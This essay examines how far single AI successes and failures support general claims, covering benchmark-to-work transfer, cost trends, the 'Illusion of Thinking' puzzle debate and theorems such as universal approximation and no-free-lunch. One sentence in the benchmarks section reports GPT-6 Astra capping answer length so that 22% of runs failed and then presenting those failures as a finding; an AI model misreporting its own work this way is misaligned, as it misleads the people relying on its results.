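Mancoridis and colleagues tested their idea on seven models and 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. They treated a correct definition as evidence of wider understanding, since a person who can define a haiku can normally recognise one. They then asked the models to classify examples, write new ones and edit existing ones. In one case GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then correctly judged that they didn't.

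The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, their "potemkin rate" was 0.55 for classifying examples, 0.40 for writing new ones and 0.40 for editing. For classification, the researchers doubled the error rate so that random guessing, which gets half of the yes-or-no answers wrong, would score 1. The models therefore misclassified about 27% of the examples. For writing, the rate is the plain error rate, so after a correct definition the models wrote a correct new example about 60% of the time.

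When the researchers also required several correct classifications before crediting a model with a concept, its performance on further examples improved only modestly. If the package belief were true, those successes should have made the next one close to certain.

The study can't show how much better models do after a correct definition than after an incorrect one, because only about 13 of its 224 definitions were wrong. That difference is what makes a correct definition evidence of wider ability. The researchers also judged from examples that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make the same mistakes as the models, but they didn't give people the same tasks. All seven models are now old. The results still support Melanie Mitchell's point that a machine may pass an exam in a different way from a person.

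Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a model scoring 95% on a random sample of exam questions should score about 95% on another sample from the same source. They doubt the step from exam questions to other uses of the same knowledge.

### Benchmark scores and real work

Most employers care whether success on benchmarks carries over to useful work, and Epoch AI tested this on its own staff's jobs. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (October 2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye graded six models on tasks such as designing graphics and planning research, by the same standards as Epoch AI's employees. A score of 100% would mean that the organisation could hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%.

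The two models were also close on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put Astra at 166 and Fable 5.1 at 164. Anyone who inferred from these scores that the models would do similar work would have been right.

But even the two models at the top of the index fell short of the employee standard. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models a month later, and none met that standard.

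One explanation is that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that require judgment. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra capped answer length so low that 22% of runs produced no answer, then reported the failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

A combined score also hides differences between subjects. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on the index's mathematics scale but trailed Fable 5.1 on software engineering, 164 to 167. Two models with similar totals may therefore suit different jobs.

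Epoch AI's work is a small class of cases, and other employers may have easier tasks or lower standards. But the November result is enough to refute the universal claim that a model that tops the benchmarks can do any desk job to an employee's standard.

Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, describes a mixture of the two beliefs in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026). He found that the model was often as good as a human expert but well behind people in important parts of many tasks. He writes that its weak spots are no longer mainly simple errors, which makes them harder to describe. They are also harder to allow for, because a user can't easily tell from one success which other tasks the model can do.

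### From a first success to a routine one

A single success, even an expensive one, can also be evidence that later systems will solve such problems cheaply and often. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

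Lower costs can make a rare success dependable if a computer can check the answers. Suppose an attempt costs $100 and succeeds 2% of the time, and a user has $100 to spend. If the price falls 13-fold each year and each independent attempt still has a 2% chance of success, the same budget buys 13 attempts after one year and 169 after two. The chance of at least one success rises from 2% to 23% after one year and 97% after two.

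If nobody can check the answers easily, extra attempts help much less, and the success rate itself has to improve. Sometimes it improves quickly. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. Hong and colleagues dropped a simple chart-making task from their test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates chart-making.

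Judging by these cases, a single AI success is of some use in forecasting. A company that dismisses a $10,000 success as too expensive may find two years later that a competitor gets the same result for under $100.

#### What falling costs do not guarantee

The 13-fold figure is an average. Roodman and Bye found that the cost falls about 75-fold a year when a model first reaches a score, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competition removes it. If so, part of the early fall comes from shrinking profit margins, and a research result that a company produced at cost may not become cheaper as quickly. A result that cost $1 million would cost $100 after about three and a half years at a steady 13-fold a year, or after about six years at 4.7-fold.

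A lower price alone doesn't bring a system any closer to "all", because a model that gets 75% of the questions right for a fraction of a cent still gets a quarter of them wrong. The price trend also comes from benchmarks, which Roodman and Bye call an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market, and they leave open whether it will continue.

In many jobs, the model is also a small part of the cost. If an expert's time to check a report costs $200, cutting the model's price from $30 to $2 reduces the total from $230 to $202. Large savings come only when the reports are good enough to use without a full check. Hong and colleagues make the same point about their own results, since a person still has to find and fix the mistakes in work that scores 65%.

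Finally, the trend concerns levels of performance that some model has already reached, so it doesn't show that models will go on to solve related problems. A proof in one branch of mathematics may become a thousand times cheaper to produce while models still can't solve a problem in a neighbouring branch.

### When one case is enough

Some questions don't require generalising from a success. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that the model solved two open problems in theoretical physics. A physicist who wanted those answers can use them however many later problems the model fails to solve. The success rate matters to someone deciding whether to pay for further attempts.

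Feasibility questions are also existential. A funding agency may want to know whether any current system can design a working experiment of a certain kind before it spends money on making the process reliable. One well-documented success is enough to show that this is possible, but only under the conditions in which it happened. If the success took $1 million and a team of specialists, it doesn't show that the task can be done with less.

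One case is also enough to refute a claim that no AI can do something. When an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture in May 2026, it refuted the claim that AI could never settle a famous open problem in mathematics, however many other problems AI fails to solve. The result is still consistent with the weaker claim that AI rarely settles such problems.

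## How one failure becomes "AI cannot do X"

A single failure leaves open whether some AI system can do the task. People who go from "this model failed" to "AI cannot do this" make the same mistake as people who take one success to show that AI can do a whole kind of task. The failure is a fact about one attempt. "AI cannot do this" means that every system fails, with every prompt and budget, on every date. In symbols, with s for a system and c for the conditions of an attempt, including its date,

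"this model failed at X" means ∃s ∃c (s fails at X under c)

"AI cannot do X" means ∀s ∀c (s fails at X under c)

Selection affects failures too. A system that succeeds in 98% of attempts has an 87% chance of failing at least once in 100, so anyone who wants a screenshot of a failure can probably get one. Some testers also choose tasks because models fail them, as Google's researchers did in November 2026 for Humanity's First Exam, a set of questions that are easy for people.

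### A "cannot" claim with its slots filled

In June 2025 Tyler Austin Harper wrote in The Atlantic that large language models "do not, cannot, and will not 'understand' anything at all". *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, a 2026 essay in The Argument, attacks his article. It describes a test of the base version of GPT-2, an old model that had only learned to continue text. Given the prompt "who was the president in 1880", GPT-2 continued with an invented story about a president who resigned and later entered Congress. The table compares that failure with Harper's claim.

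| Slot | GPT-2's failure | Harper's claim |
|---|---|---|
| System | one base model from 2019 | every large language model |
| Date | one day in 2026 | now and in the future |
| Task | naming the US president in 1880 | understanding anything |
| Attempts | one | any number |
| Prompt, tools and budget | one line of text, on a laptop | any |
| Quality standard | the right name | "understand", with no test |

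Harper based his claim on how the models work, which he described as guessing the next word, rather than on a failure like this one. The essay replies that word prediction is only the first stage of training, and that later stages teach a model to follow instructions and to prefer accurate answers. As evidence against Harper, it describes how Claude edited a video game's code, read an error message in a screenshot and fixed the fault.

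Whether that refutes Harper depends on the last row of the table. Without a test for "understand", his defenders can call any success mimicry.

### Performance and competence

Linguists distinguish competence, what a person knows or can do, from performance, what the person does on one occasion. A fluent speaker who is tired may garble a sentence without having lost the language. In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to comparisons between people and machines. A machine may fail a test because it lacks the ability, or because something else about the test keeps it from showing the ability. Firestone argued that a fair comparison has to account for both possibilities, for example by putting the same constraints on people and machines or adapting the task to each.

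A reader of Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, found a possible example in 2025. ChatGPT's pictures of watches nearly always showed ten past ten, whatever time the reader asked for. When the reader asked for code to draw a watch at 3:20, ChatGPT still got the hands wrong, but no longer set them to ten past ten. The reader concluded that ChatGPT had understood the request and had trouble producing the picture.

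The distinction is easy to abuse, because a model's defenders can blame every failure on performance. They need to show conditions under which the model succeeds. Harding and Sharadin include this requirement in their definition of capability by counting a model as capable only if it succeeds reliably under at least one set of conditions.

In 2020, the independent writer Gwern Branwen wrote of GPT-3 that sampling a model's answers can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence. A correct answer shows that the model had the knowledge, unless luck or a hint in the prompt explains it. If a prompt fails, a better one may still work.

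### Elicitation and lower bounds

Elicitation means the prompts, tools, budget and other efforts that testers use to get a system's best performance. Let p(c) be a system's success rate under conditions c, and let T be the conditions that the testers tried. Then

highest p(c) for c in T ≤ highest p(c) for any c

The best result in a test is therefore a lower bound on what the system can do. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to multiply 7,869 by longer and longer numbers. Its accuracy rose when the prompt told it to rewrite the numbers as polynomials, with a power of x marking each digit's place. With that prompt, Flash also beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, when Pro was given a plain prompt. Testers who used only the plain prompt would have underestimated Flash.

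The inequality holds for true success rates, but a measured score can be higher or lower than the true rate. A leaked answer or a lucky sample makes it too high. A small sample can also fail to show a real ability. For example, a system that succeeds 2% of the time has a 60% chance of failing 25 times in a row.

A lower bound may still be close to the truth. The more prompts, tools and budgets testers try without success, the less likely an untried one is to work. So anyone who reports a failure should say how hard the testers tried.

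### "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known recent argument from failure is Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). It tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules.

| Puzzle | Goal | Fewest moves | Where accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | move n disks to another peg, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 | from 7 or 8 disks |
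| Checker Jumping | swap n red and n blue checkers by slides and jumps | (n + 1)² − 1 | about 4 of each colour |
| River Crossing | ferry n actors and their agents, keeping each actor away from rival agents unless their own is there | 11 for 3 pairs | about 3 pairs |
| Blocks World | rearrange stacks of blocks | varies | 4 or 30 blocks for DeepSeek-R1, depending on a setting |

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Shojaee and colleagues analysed 25 answers for each model and puzzle size, and gave Claude and DeepSeek up to 64,000 tokens per answer. In every puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond some size. Near that point the models wrote shorter chains of thought, although they were well below the token limit. Putting the solution method in the prompt did not help on the two puzzles where the researchers tried it.

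Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities" and that current approaches may face fundamental barriers. They acknowledged that the puzzles test only a narrow part of reasoning. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, wrote about the results in The Guardian under the headline "When billion-dollar AIs break down over puzzles a child can do". The headline leaves out the size of the puzzles. Claude solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time, and the eight-disk one takes 255 moves.

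The last row of the table shows how much the conditions matter. DeepSeek-R1 collapsed at 4 blocks when it always chose the most likely next token, but not until 30 blocks when it chose partly at random.

#### Output limits and impossible puzzles

Lawsen (2025), who credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, published the first reply within days. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* argues that the test mistook a limit on answer length for inability. At about 10 tokens a move, a Tower of Hanoi solution with n disks takes 10(2ⁿ − 1) tokens. Twelve disks need 40,950 tokens and thirteen need 81,910, more than the 64,000 allowed. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped the puzzles with more than twelve disks.

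But eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens, so the limit can't explain a collapse at that size. An early version of Lawsen's reply assumed that models repeat the whole list of moves at every step, which would have used up the tokens at about eight disks. After readers pointed out that models don't do this, he argued instead that they stop early by choice. One model had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

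Shojaee and colleagues answer that the models go wrong long before the end. With eight disks, the first illegal move comes around move 40. This is strong evidence against Lawsen's explanation, because a model that just stopped early would leave a correct but unfinished list.

Lawsen was right that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, and Shojaee and colleagues had marked models as failing such puzzles. They now use fewer than six pairs. They add that accuracy had mostly collapsed by three pairs, a size that has a solution, so the impossible puzzles don't explain the early collapse.

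Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks. The models nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials to give a reliable rate. Shojaee and colleagues object that such programs are standard and probably in the training data, so writing one reveals little about step-by-step reasoning. The two sides are describing different tasks, and the models could write the program at sizes where they could not write out the moves.

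#### Retests and a possible cause

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They kept each answer short by asking for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, but the model still failed consistently with about eight or more disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also found that output limits were not the main problem, since no answer in its Tower of Hanoi tests ran out of tokens.

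On River Crossing, Gemini solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs and four seats. It had the most trouble with five pairs and three seats, which allow very few valid solutions. It also had little difficulty with two-seat boats, although the models the Apple team tested had failed to carry three pairs in one. These results disproved the claim "Reasoning models cannot solve River Crossing" within weeks of the original paper, but the Tower of Hanoi result still held.

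Small errors can make a model's success rate collapse suddenly as puzzles get longer, which can be mistaken for the limit of an ability. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) propose that true reasoning should get worse gradually as puzzles grow, while pattern matching should collapse abruptly. Yet they also approximate the chance of solving a puzzle in L moves as pᴸ, where p is the probability of getting each move right. At p = 0.99, a model would solve the Tower of Hanoi with five disks 73% of the time, with seven disks 28% and with nine disks 0.6%. Its success rate collapses because L roughly doubles with each added disk, even though the model is equally reliable on every move.

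Raju and Netrapalli found that a formula of this simple kind fits real errors poorly. They suggest that small errors in attention, the mechanism by which a model picks out the relevant earlier tokens, add up until they cross a threshold. In a simple case, their formula for accuracy on a task of length c is

1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

where r measures the noise per token. If r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. The general formula has one more adjustable number and fitted most results from three models on eight tasks, including Tower of Hanoi with the method supplied. It failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on plain addition. The good fits make accumulated error a serious rival to "collapse of reasoning", though a curve with two adjustable numbers can fit many gradual declines.

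#### A million moves without a mistake

If small errors are the cause, catching them should help. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that does not write a long chain of thought. A program gave the model the strategy and the current position, and asked for one move at a time. It threw away answers that were too long or badly formatted, and counted the rest as votes until one answer led by three. The system solved Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, making 1,048,575 moves without an error.

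If the right answer has probability p and competes with one wrong answer, a lead of k votes picks the right one with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves. The formula assumes independent errors. Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found in *LEAD* that this assumption fails in Checker Jumping, where a model may repeat the same mistake on a few hard moves, so that more votes only confirm the wrong answer. For example, o4-mini tended to lose one checker from a long row of the same colour.

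Pushkin and Abbé had the models predict several moves ahead and combined the overlapping predictions. With this method, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with 13 checkers of each colour, using about 7 million tokens per solution. Voting on single moves had solved none at that size. GPT-5.2 solved 80% of puzzles with 17 checkers of each colour, which take 323 moves, while the Apple team's models had collapsed at 24 moves.

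These results refute the claim that systems built on language models cannot carry out long chains of moves. They don't show that one model can find and write out the solution in a single answer, because both teams supplied the strategy and wrapped the model in a program that checked its work.

### A bet on image generation

In June 2022 Scott Alexander and a reader called Vitor made a bet about AI image generators, which often mixed up the parts of a scene. Given a prompt for a woman with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth, a generator might put the key somewhere else. Alexander expected a solution within three years. Vitor thought that truly solving the problem would take something close to general intelligence.

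They agreed that on 1 June 2025 they would give the best available system five prompts and generate ten images for each. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one image was right in every detail. Three months after making the bet, he announced that he had won, but he withdrew the announcement after readers disputed the images. OpenAI's GPT-4o met the terms in 2025, before the deadline.

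The bet specified a task, a number of attempts, a standard and a date, so both sides could tell who had won. It tested whether a system could produce the images at all, not how often. A system with only a one-in-ten chance of getting each image right would still have had about a 77% chance of winning the bet for Alexander.

Marcus objected on Astral Codex Ten that the win did not address his claims, such as his prediction that scaling training data would not by itself fix false statements and faulty reasoning. He was right that these are separate claims. Other readers replied that Alexander had never said he was answering those claims.

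### What repeated failures support

Sceptics can defend a negative claim if they limit it to what testers have tried. One such claim is that reasoning models released by mid-2025 rarely solved Tower of Hanoi with ten or more disks when they wrote out the moves without tools or outside checking. Several teams found this with different models, whether or not the prompt included the method, and whether the models gave the moves in one answer or several. A later success with a different set-up doesn't refute the claim.

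When a newer model succeeds, people often replace "AI cannot" with "AI could not then" and treat the question as settled, which can hide a pattern of similar failures. Marcus argues that well-known examples are poor tests of broad ability because companies can train on them. A model may then pass the famous example and fail the next one like it. Newer models may also solve puzzles that older models failed, but fail larger versions. Utsho and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles and again found that accuracy started high and dropped sharply as the puzzles got larger. Improvement on one kind of puzzle did not carry over to others.

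Two negative claims fit the early results, and they differ only in the order of the quantifiers:

- For every model, there is a puzzle size at which it fails.
- There is a puzzle size at which every model fails.

A better model can refute the second claim at any size a sceptic names, but the first may still be true. The first claim is also true of people, since anyone who writes out enough moves by hand will eventually make a mistake. To show a weakness specific to AI, a sceptic would need to compare the models with people working under similar conditions.

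### Benchmark failures and an impossibility claim

Some sceptics make the full universal claim. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that no machine will ever achieve artificial general intelligence, meaning intelligence as general as a human's. Their main argument, that mathematics cannot adequately model systems as complex as people, does not depend on test results. They accept that benchmark failures, which they call "contingent and particular", do not prove their "modal and universal" claim.

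Landgrebe and Smith use the benchmark evidence mainly to argue that high scores don't show general intelligence. One example is SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair that OpenAI stopped reporting in February 2026. OpenAI had found that several models could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory, which inflates scores. It had also checked 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and found serious flaws in 59.4%, including tests that rejected correct solutions. Such flaws make models look worse than they are. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that the benchmark "overstated capability", but OpenAI found errors in both directions and did not measure which was larger.

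Later in the paper they go further and predict that tests on fresh material will provide evidence that machines will not become intelligent, because machines cannot cope with token sequences absent from their training data. They call this "already obvious" from *The Illusion of Thinking*, and cite none of the replies to it. Tower of Hanoi is a poor example, since its solutions are all over the internet and the models could write a program for it. River Crossing with many pairs is probably rarer online, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro solved it with 100 pairs.

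By Landgrebe and Smith's own distinction, no number of failures on fresh tests could establish a claim about every future machine, but a single success on new material would refute the claim that machines cannot cope with it. Six weeks after the paper's date, Alpöge released a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, and no training data could have contained that proof. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that mathematics is not the open-ended, changing environment they have in mind. That would protect their claim about general intelligence, but not their broader claim about unfamiliar sequences.

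## Theorems and arguments about every possible AI system

A mathematical proof can sometimes establish a claim about every possible machine, which no finite number of tests can do. Optimists and sceptics about AI both cite theorems that cover all neural networks or all methods of learning. These theorems have precise quantifiers, but people who summarise them in a sentence often drop a quantifier or change the order.

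### Universal approximation

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns inputs into outputs. Optimists often cite the universal approximation theorem, which Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, among others, proved in 1989. In a common version, for every continuous function f on a bounded closed region K, and every error tolerance ε above zero, there exists a network g that stays within ε of f throughout the region:

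∀f ∀ε > 0 ∃g ∀x ∈ K: |g(x) − f(x)| < ε

A simple kind of network approximates a curve with straight pieces, one for each of its units. For the function x² between 0 and 1, five units can keep the error within 0.01, and 50 units can keep it within 0.0001. The network comes after the function and the tolerance in the formula, so it can be different for each combination of the two.

The claim "One network can approximate anything" reverses that order and is false. For example, a network that stays within 0.1 of the constant function 0 is at least 0.9 away from the constant function 1. A chatbot that does many tasks is no exception, because it computes one very large function whose input includes the prompt.

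The theorem also guarantees nothing outside the region. At x = 10, the five-unit network for x² gives 17.2 instead of 100.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will find the network. Training adjusts the weights to fit a finite set of examples. If the examples are the values of x² at 0, 0.5 and 1, a network whose graph is two straight lines joining those points fits them but is wrong almost everywhere in between. Infinitely many other networks fit the three points, and some are much further from x².

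In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, the computer scientist Guerzhoy (2026) uses the theorem to distinguish what a network can represent from what it can learn. Some sceptics argue that language models lack a "world model", an internal picture of how the world works. Guerzhoy treats this as a claim about learning, because a large enough network could probably represent a world model but might not learn one from text. He finds that surprisingly many sceptical arguments amount to claims about learning.

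Landgrebe and Smith report that their opponents cite universal approximation together with the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, roughly the idea that one universal computer could simulate any physical process. The computer can be the same for every process, but each process still needs its own program, and somebody has to find it. Even if the principle is true and covers human thought, it supports only the claim that a suitable program exists.

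### No free lunch

Sceptics have a theorem of their own. David Wolpert showed in the 1990s that no learning method is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. In a simple version, the inputs form a finite list and a rule f labels each one "yes" or "no". For any two learning methods A and B that have seen the same inputs,

Σ acc(A, f) = Σ acc(B, f)

where each sum runs over every possible rule f, and acc is the expected accuracy on the inputs that the method has not seen.

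Suppose there are eight inputs, and so 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. A learner sees the labels of six inputs, which leaves four rules that fit. The table shows how many of the other two labels each of two predictions gets right.

| True labels | Predict "yes, yes" | Predict "yes, no" |
|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | 2 | 1 |
| yes, no | 1 | 2 |
| no, yes | 1 | 0 |
| no, no | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

Any other prediction for the remaining two labels also gets one right on average. Even if all six known labels were "yes", a learner that predicted "no" for both would do as well on average as one that predicted "yes".

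The no-free-lunch theorem does not show that a generally capable AI is impossible, though people sometimes conclude that it does. It averages a learner's performance over all possible rules with equal weight, and almost all of those rules are patternless. A black-and-white picture of 10 by 10 pixels can take 2¹⁰⁰ forms. Most ways of labelling those forms "yes" or "no" look like coin flips, and nobody needs to learn them. The theorem also applies to people, who learn a great deal even though they would do no better than a coin if they faced all possible rules equally often.

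Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that a good model exists for any particular computable function. Every learning method has an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some rules over others, and this bias can suit the problem. For example, convolutional networks seem to learn easily from photographs because their structure suits natural images. The no-free-lunch theorem rules out a method that beats all others on every possible problem, but one method could still beat the rest on every problem people care about.

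### Is human-like AI intractable?

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a much stronger claim. They say they have formally proved that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n². A number of steps that grows like 2ⁿ is too fast to qualify. For n = 100, n² is 10,000, but 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

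The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data and may use any learning method, present or future. The data are pairs of situations and human responses, drawn from a distribution D. From these samples, Dr. Ingenia must find a program A, no longer than a given limit, such that

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s is the subset that people might show in situation s, and n is the length of the situation's description. The margin ε(n) may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. If 5 of 100 possible behaviours are human-like in each situation, a random choice is right 5% of the time, and a program that scored 5.1% at every length would be good enough. Dr. Ingenia needs only a non-negligible probability of finding such a program.

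The proof is by contradiction:

1. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable. The solver gets samples of strings labelled 0 or 1, and a promise that either a short, efficient program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin. The solver must say which.
2. Suppose Dr. Ingenia had an efficient learning method. The solver could run it on the samples several times and test the resulting programs on new samples. If one clearly beat chance, the perfect program would have to exist. If none did, it almost certainly wouldn't.
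3. The method would therefore solve an intractable puzzle efficiently, so no such method exists.

Like most of its kind, the proof assumes that certain problems have no efficient solution, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

Van Rooij and colleagues grant that a suitable program exists, but claim that nobody can find it with realistic resources and that AI systems built in the next few decades will be "decoys" that only seem human-like. This is easy to confuse with the claim that no such program exists. One writer on the Humanist mailing list, who could find no fault in the proof, first called AGI based on machine learning "inherently impossible" in a post titled *AI and ML*, then corrected this in the next sentence to possible in principle but infeasible.

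#### Which data the proof covers

Guerzhoy objects that D changes its meaning between the informal problem and the proof. In the informal problem, D is the distribution of human behaviour. In the proof, it can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. With M for a learning method and H for human behaviour, the two claims are:

- Proved: ∀M ∃D (M cannot learn D efficiently)
- Announced: ∀M (M cannot learn H efficiently)

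The proof shows that each learning method fails on some distribution, which may differ between methods and need not resemble anything people do. For example, it could consist of outputs from a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can recover it.

Guerzhoy shows the gap by replacing "human-like AI" in the proof with "recognising the pictures in ImageNet", a collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that this task is intractable too, yet a neural network learned to do it well in 2012. A similar substitution would "prove" that no machine can efficiently learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

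Van Rooij and colleagues argue that because Dr. Ingenia works under ideal conditions, their result is a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. Perfect data do make the task easier. But Guerzhoy replies that a method that works for every distribution may be much harder to find than one that works for human behaviour, so the result is not a lower bound.

A defender could try to repair the proof by arguing that human behaviour includes the hard cases, since people can carry out very complicated algorithms with pen and paper. For instance, someone might encrypt messages with a secret random key, and no learner could predict the result without the key. Guerzhoy accepts the example but finds it uninteresting as a test of human-like AI. He adds that learning an algorithm might become easier if the data also included people's intermediate steps. He claims only that the proof leaves open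 whether human behaviour is learnable.

#### Answers to the objection

*Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, a later review for psychologists by van Rooij and Guest, restates the result without discussing Guerzhoy's objection. They write that "sooner will the sun die out than that we will create AGI". The theorem can't support that comparison even if D really is human behaviour. Intractability describes how the work grows as situations get longer without limit, and doesn't determine how many years the work would take for situations of the length people face.

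In the 2024 paper, van Rooij and colleagues respond to the apparent success of existing AI by predicting that systems will look human-like in loose tests and fail rigorous ones. They tell anyone who finds an AI very human-like that "you are not testing it critically enough". Failures in rigorous tests would fit their view, but also many others. Also, if every success counts as a sign of poor testing, no test result could refute the claim, which Popper's rule forbids.

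The theorem's standard is also very low. In written conversation, a random string of characters is almost never a sensible reply, so language models beat chance easily. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that a system has to keep beating chance as situations become longer and more complex. The theorem does require this, but applying it to people still depends on the missing step about D.

Guerzhoy adds an argument from evolution. If people are physical organisms, a physical process produced human-level language. Anyone who thinks that no physical process could produce it efficiently must accept either that the supposedly hard problems have efficient solutions, or that human language was an astronomically unlikely accident. The argument counts against sweeping claims that human-level language cannot feasibly be produced. It doesn't show that a machine can learn such language from samples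 of human behaviour, since evolution produced it without any.

### Can language models learn "every"?

In *Limits for learning with Language Models*, Asher, Bhar and colleagues (2023) present a proof about the universal quantifier and argue that language models cannot learn the full meaning of "every". They say this limit matters for tasks such as telling a robot to tighten every screw of a door.

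Their example is the sentence "Every object is blue". A model reads lists such as "a₁ is blue, a₂ is blue, a₃ is not blue" and has to learn which lists are consistent with the sentence. It trains on lists of up to n objects, where the rules "every object is blue" and "the first n objects are blue" always give the same answer. Any m further objects can be blue or not blue in 2ᵐ combinations, and a learner that starts with no preference among the rules has no reason to pick the one that requires them all to be blue. The two unseen labels in the no-free-lunch example pose the same problem.

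Asher and colleagues also argue from the fact that models calculate the probability of a text by multiplying the probabilities of its words. If a model gave each correct entry in a list a probability of 99%, a correct list of 100 entries would get 37% and one of 500 entries 0.7%. They count a model as having learned "every" only if the probability of every correct list, however long, stays above one fixed threshold. Much of the result depends on this definition, which a model could fail even if it gave every correct list a far higher probability than any incorrect list of the same length.

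The proof covers language models of any size that learn by predicting text, if they satisfy one of two conditions:

- their probabilities shrink with length in the way just described
- they start with no preference among the rules and learn only from examples

Asher and colleagues say they don't know whether their results hold under other assumptions about learning, and they suggest building knowledge of language into models to get round the limit. The proof therefore doesn't cover all AI. A three-line program that checks each object in turn can handle "every" for a finite list of any length, and a language model that writes and runs such a program is outside the proof's set-up. Asher and colleagues doubt that external tools would make a model's understanding reliable, but they argue this separately and don't prove it.

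The order of the quantifiers matters here as it did for puzzle sizes. The proof implies that for each model it covers, there is a length at which that model fails. It doesn't specify that length or establish a single length at which all models fail. A door has only a few screws, so the robot's owner can't use the theorem to predict whether the robot will miss one.

Asher and colleagues also tested some models. RoBERTa-large, a small model by today's standards, correctly classified all nine lists in which every object fitted the description. It detected the exception in only 4 of the 53 other lists, and never in a list of five or more objects. BERT-large missed the exception even in lists of two objects. GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT did better, but their answers changed from one day to the next.

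These failures are compatible with the theorem, but a limit at some unspecified length doesn't predict trouble with two objects. The failures also don't show that later models can't reason with "every". The Riemann hypothesis is a statement about every non-trivial zero of the zeta function, and Claude helped to find a correct proof of it.

### The space of possible minds

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, has argued that people should distrust claims about all possible AIs. Human brains share the same basic parts, so human minds make up a tiny part of the space of possible minds, and "artificial intelligence" covers all the rest. If designing a mind involves a billion yes-or-no choices, there are 2^1,000,000,000 possible designs, a number with about 301 million digits. That gives "every possible AI does Y" that many chances to be false and "some possible AI does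 Y" as many chances to be true.

The formula for repeated attempts also shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose there are only 1,000 designs, and each independently has a property with probability q. The chance that all of them have it is 0.004% even if q is 99%, and the chance that at least one has it is 99.996% even if q is 1%.

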